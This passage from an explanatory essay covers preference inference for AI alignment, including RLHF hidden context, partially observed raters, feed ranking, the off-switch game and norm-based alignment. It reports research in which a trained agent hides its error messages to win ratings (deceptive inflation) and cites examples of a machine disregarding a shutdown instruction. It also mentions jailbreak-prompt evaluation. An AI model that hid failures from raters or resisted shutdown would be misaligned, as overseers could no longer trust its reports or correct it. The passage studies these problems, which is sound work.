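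A survey of cyclists shows what this can do. Suppose 60% rank the river road first, the park second and the ring road last, while 40% rank the park first, the ring road second and the river last:

| | Wins against park | Wins against river | Wins against ring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park path | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| River road | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Ring road | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

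The park gets the highest score, although most cyclists prefer the river road to either alternative. The fitted scores predict that the park will beat the river in 58% of comparisons, but the true figure is 40%. If the survey had left out the ring road, the river would have won. The cyclists who favour the river can also make it win by lying. If they all claim to like the park least, its average falls to 40%, the ring road's rises to 50%, and the river wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have the same incentive to misreport their opinions of a chatbot's answers.

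Whether the park is a bad result depends on how much the two groups care, which the comparisons don't record. In another example from the paper, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and 80% of its users come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose reading about it makes a high-income student worse off by 1 unit and a low-income student better off by 20. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but they prefer it in only 20% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

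They also find that hidden context does no harm if it adds independent random noise of the same kind to the value of every answer. The scores then rank answers by their average value, as developers hope. Grants don't fit this case, because income changes the value of one particular answer in a consistent direction.

Their remedy is to fit a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters, and a developer can then judge an answer by the bottom of its range. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the program which was which. They then gave the program pairs of answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies:

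| Scoring method | Data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, judged by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the bottom of the range roughly halved the failures compared with using a single score, but lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. The method works here because the harmful answers are the ones the two kinds of rater disagree about. It would be less suitable for the Pell Grant example, since a cautious system would avoid any answer that a minority strongly dislikes, even if another minority badly needs it.

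### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also miss much of what they are rating. An AI agent that installs software may run hundreds of commands, while the user sees only a short log. Like the commuter's trip durations, the log summarises the trajectory, but the agent can influence what goes into it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that raters form beliefs about what happened from what they see, and choose Boltzmann-rationally according to those beliefs. Standard RLHF instead treats each rating as an evaluation of what actually happened.

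In one of their examples, an agent can try to install a program and can hide any error messages. If the log doesn't mention the program, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. To put numbers on this, suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 and always appears in the log, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −7 because it is harder to repair. Doing nothing is worth 0. The average ratings then depend on how often the rater suspects that a silent log hides a failure:

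| What the agent does | True average | Rating if the rater suspects 10% | Rating if the rater suspects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.65 | −0.15 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.7 | −6.3 |

With the trusting rater, training teaches the agent to hide its errors, which is the worst of the three policies. Training favours honest logging only if the rater suspects a hidden failure behind more than 71% of silent logs.

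A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent chooses a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. A rater who assumes that silence means the agent did nothing will reward the log. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and they call the hiding of errors *deceptive inflation*. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

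They prove that at least one of deceptive inflation and overjustification must occur whenever training replaces the best policy with a worse one that gets better ratings, provided that what happened determines exactly what the rater sees. A policy's average rating equals its true average value, plus the average amount by which raters overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. If the new policy has a higher rating but a lower true value, raters must overestimate it more than the best policy or underestimate it less. More overestimation is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation at the expense of true value is overjustification.

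Even a developer who knew exactly what raters believe could only partly correct for those beliefs. In the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The ratings therefore depend only on the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward that gives a huge bonus for success with the messages switched off, and an offsetting penalty for success with them on, fits the ratings perfectly. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

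Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated cases. The corrected version of RLHF found the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory had left the answer open in that case. They also prove that, where no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Finding out what raters believe is harder, since people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, and different raters will believe different things.

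### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a far larger scale. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all of them in random order, without seeing which list each came from. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

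| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political topics | −0.18 |

Across all topics, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so an observer who equated engagement with value would conclude that users liked its political selection too.

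*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap after Twitter became X. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the researchers surveyed 715 users on a standard scale of 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's feeds on the same scale. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people often reply to a post because it angers them, and the algorithm counts the reply as a sign of interest.

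Users' survey answers may misrepresent their values, just as their clicks can. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by those answers. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Someone who values a fair picture of politics might reject such a list on reflection, even though it follows from their own answers. The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform with more civil posts from the other side to choose from might get a better result.

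### Recovering the rewards of language models

Researchers have also used these methods to find out what a language model learned from its ratings. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) start with a model trained to avoid toxic language. They pair its answers with those of the original model and look for a reward that scores the trained model's answers higher. The reward is a weighted sum of numbers that represent the text, so each pair rules out the weights that would score the original model's answer higher.

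Many weights remain feasible. To narrow them down, Patel and colleagues focus more on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly, and require the better answer in those pairs to score higher by a minimum margin. They prove that this requirement shrinks the feasible set. They also report that the recovered rewards were closer to the true reward than those from standard methods, and reduced toxicity almost as well as the true reward when used to retrain a model.

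The proof shows less than it might seem to, because multiplying all the weights by a large enough number turns any win into a win by the required margin without changing the order of any answers. The margin therefore rules out no previously feasible ranking, apart from exact ties. The better results must come from how training picks a reward within the feasible set, or from toxicity labels, which are new evidence that the method can use where they exist.

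An auditor might want to know how fair or harmful an AI system believes its own decisions to be, as well as which answers it favours. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't reveal those beliefs, because different internal models can fit the same decisions.

### Staying uncertain and deferring to people

In Russell's proposal, called an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same world, and the machine's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it treats as unknown. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* adds the assumption that the person acts "roughly" in accordance with those preferences. The machine can then learn from the person's actions as they interact, instead of inferring a reward once and maximising it, and both have a reason to make those actions informative. A commuter who knew that an assistant was learning might take an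 extra ride through the park to show that the park was open. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argues that uncertainty about the objective makes machines more controllable and more deferential.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, explains why an assistant can do better by deferring to the person it helps. Suppose an assistant can switch the commuter's daily route to a new tunnel. It calculates a 60% chance that the change is worth 5 minutes a trip to the commuter and a 40% chance that it is as bad as 10 extra minutes. Making the change is worth −1 minute on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. But if the assistant proposes the change and the commuter accepts it only when it is an improvement, the average is 0.6 × 5 = 3 minutes. Deferring is best here because the commuter knows whether the change is an improvement and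 the assistant doesn't.

The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and it can disappear if people make mistakes:

| Assistant's estimate that the change is good | Changes the route | Defers to a commuter who never errs | Defers to a commuter who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 4.25 | 4.75 | 3.7 |

In the bottom right case, the assistant calculates that it does better by ignoring the commuter. That is sensible if the 95% is right. But the assistant got this figure by interpreting behaviour through a model of choice, and a wrong model can make it confident of something false, as happened with Alice's six idle days. The assistant would then also treat the commuter's protests as errors. Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), giving examples in which a design mistake leads a machine to disregard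 an instruction to shut down. A designer can reduce the risk by having the machine consider a very wide range of rewards and choice models. But with a wider range, the machine learns less from each action and has to stop and ask more often.

### Asking as well as watching

Sen complained that revealed preference theory neglected the obvious alternative of talking to people, which can add a lot to what an observer learns from behaviour. Suppose an observer asks the commuter whether the park is closed or just unpleasant, and the commuter answers such questions correctly 95% of the time. The answer "closed" then favours a closure over a dislike by 19 to 1. The observer would have to see the commuter avoid the park for nearly 200 days to get equally strong evidence for a closure over a 10-minute dislike.

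Questions also let a program combine sources with different weaknesses. The reward-rational choice framework, introduced earlier with the Boltzmann formula, treats an answer as a choice from a set of options, so a program can use trips, ratings and answers to update the same estimate. Behaviour covers thousands of small decisions, too many to ask about in a survey, while questions can cover situations that haven't happened yet, such as a flood.

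The main objection to asking people is that an answer is also behaviour, so it needs its own model of error. People say what sounds respectable, answer differently when the wording changes, and predict their own reactions badly. A program that treats replies as more reliable than they are will reach wrong conclusions with too much confidence, just as it would if it made the same mistake with clicks. Asking also doesn't solve the problem of adaptation, because a commuter who has come to think of the park as dull will sincerely say so.

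### Agreed norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are evidence about a person's values but shouldn't be the target of alignment. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out much of what values mean to people, and that some values can't be weighed on a single scale at all. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone the system affects should help negotiate those standards.

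For a route planner, the standards might be to recommend only legal routes, disclose any payment from shops along the way, and keep people's travel records private. Following these standards doesn't require knowing whether the commuter dislikes the park. Cyclists with opposite tastes can also accept the same standards, whereas any single ranking of routes must disappoint some of them.

But agreement is hard to reach, and it may reflect who had the most power in the negotiation. People who have adapted to a bad position may accept terms they would refuse if they had better alternatives. Norms also need interpretation. An adviser can't follow even a reasonable norm like "act in the client's interest" without some idea of what the client wants. If nobody has written the norms down, a machine would have to infer them from what people do, avoid and criticise. It would face the same difficulty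 as the observer of the empty park, who can't tell from the absence of cyclists whether a rule keeps them out.
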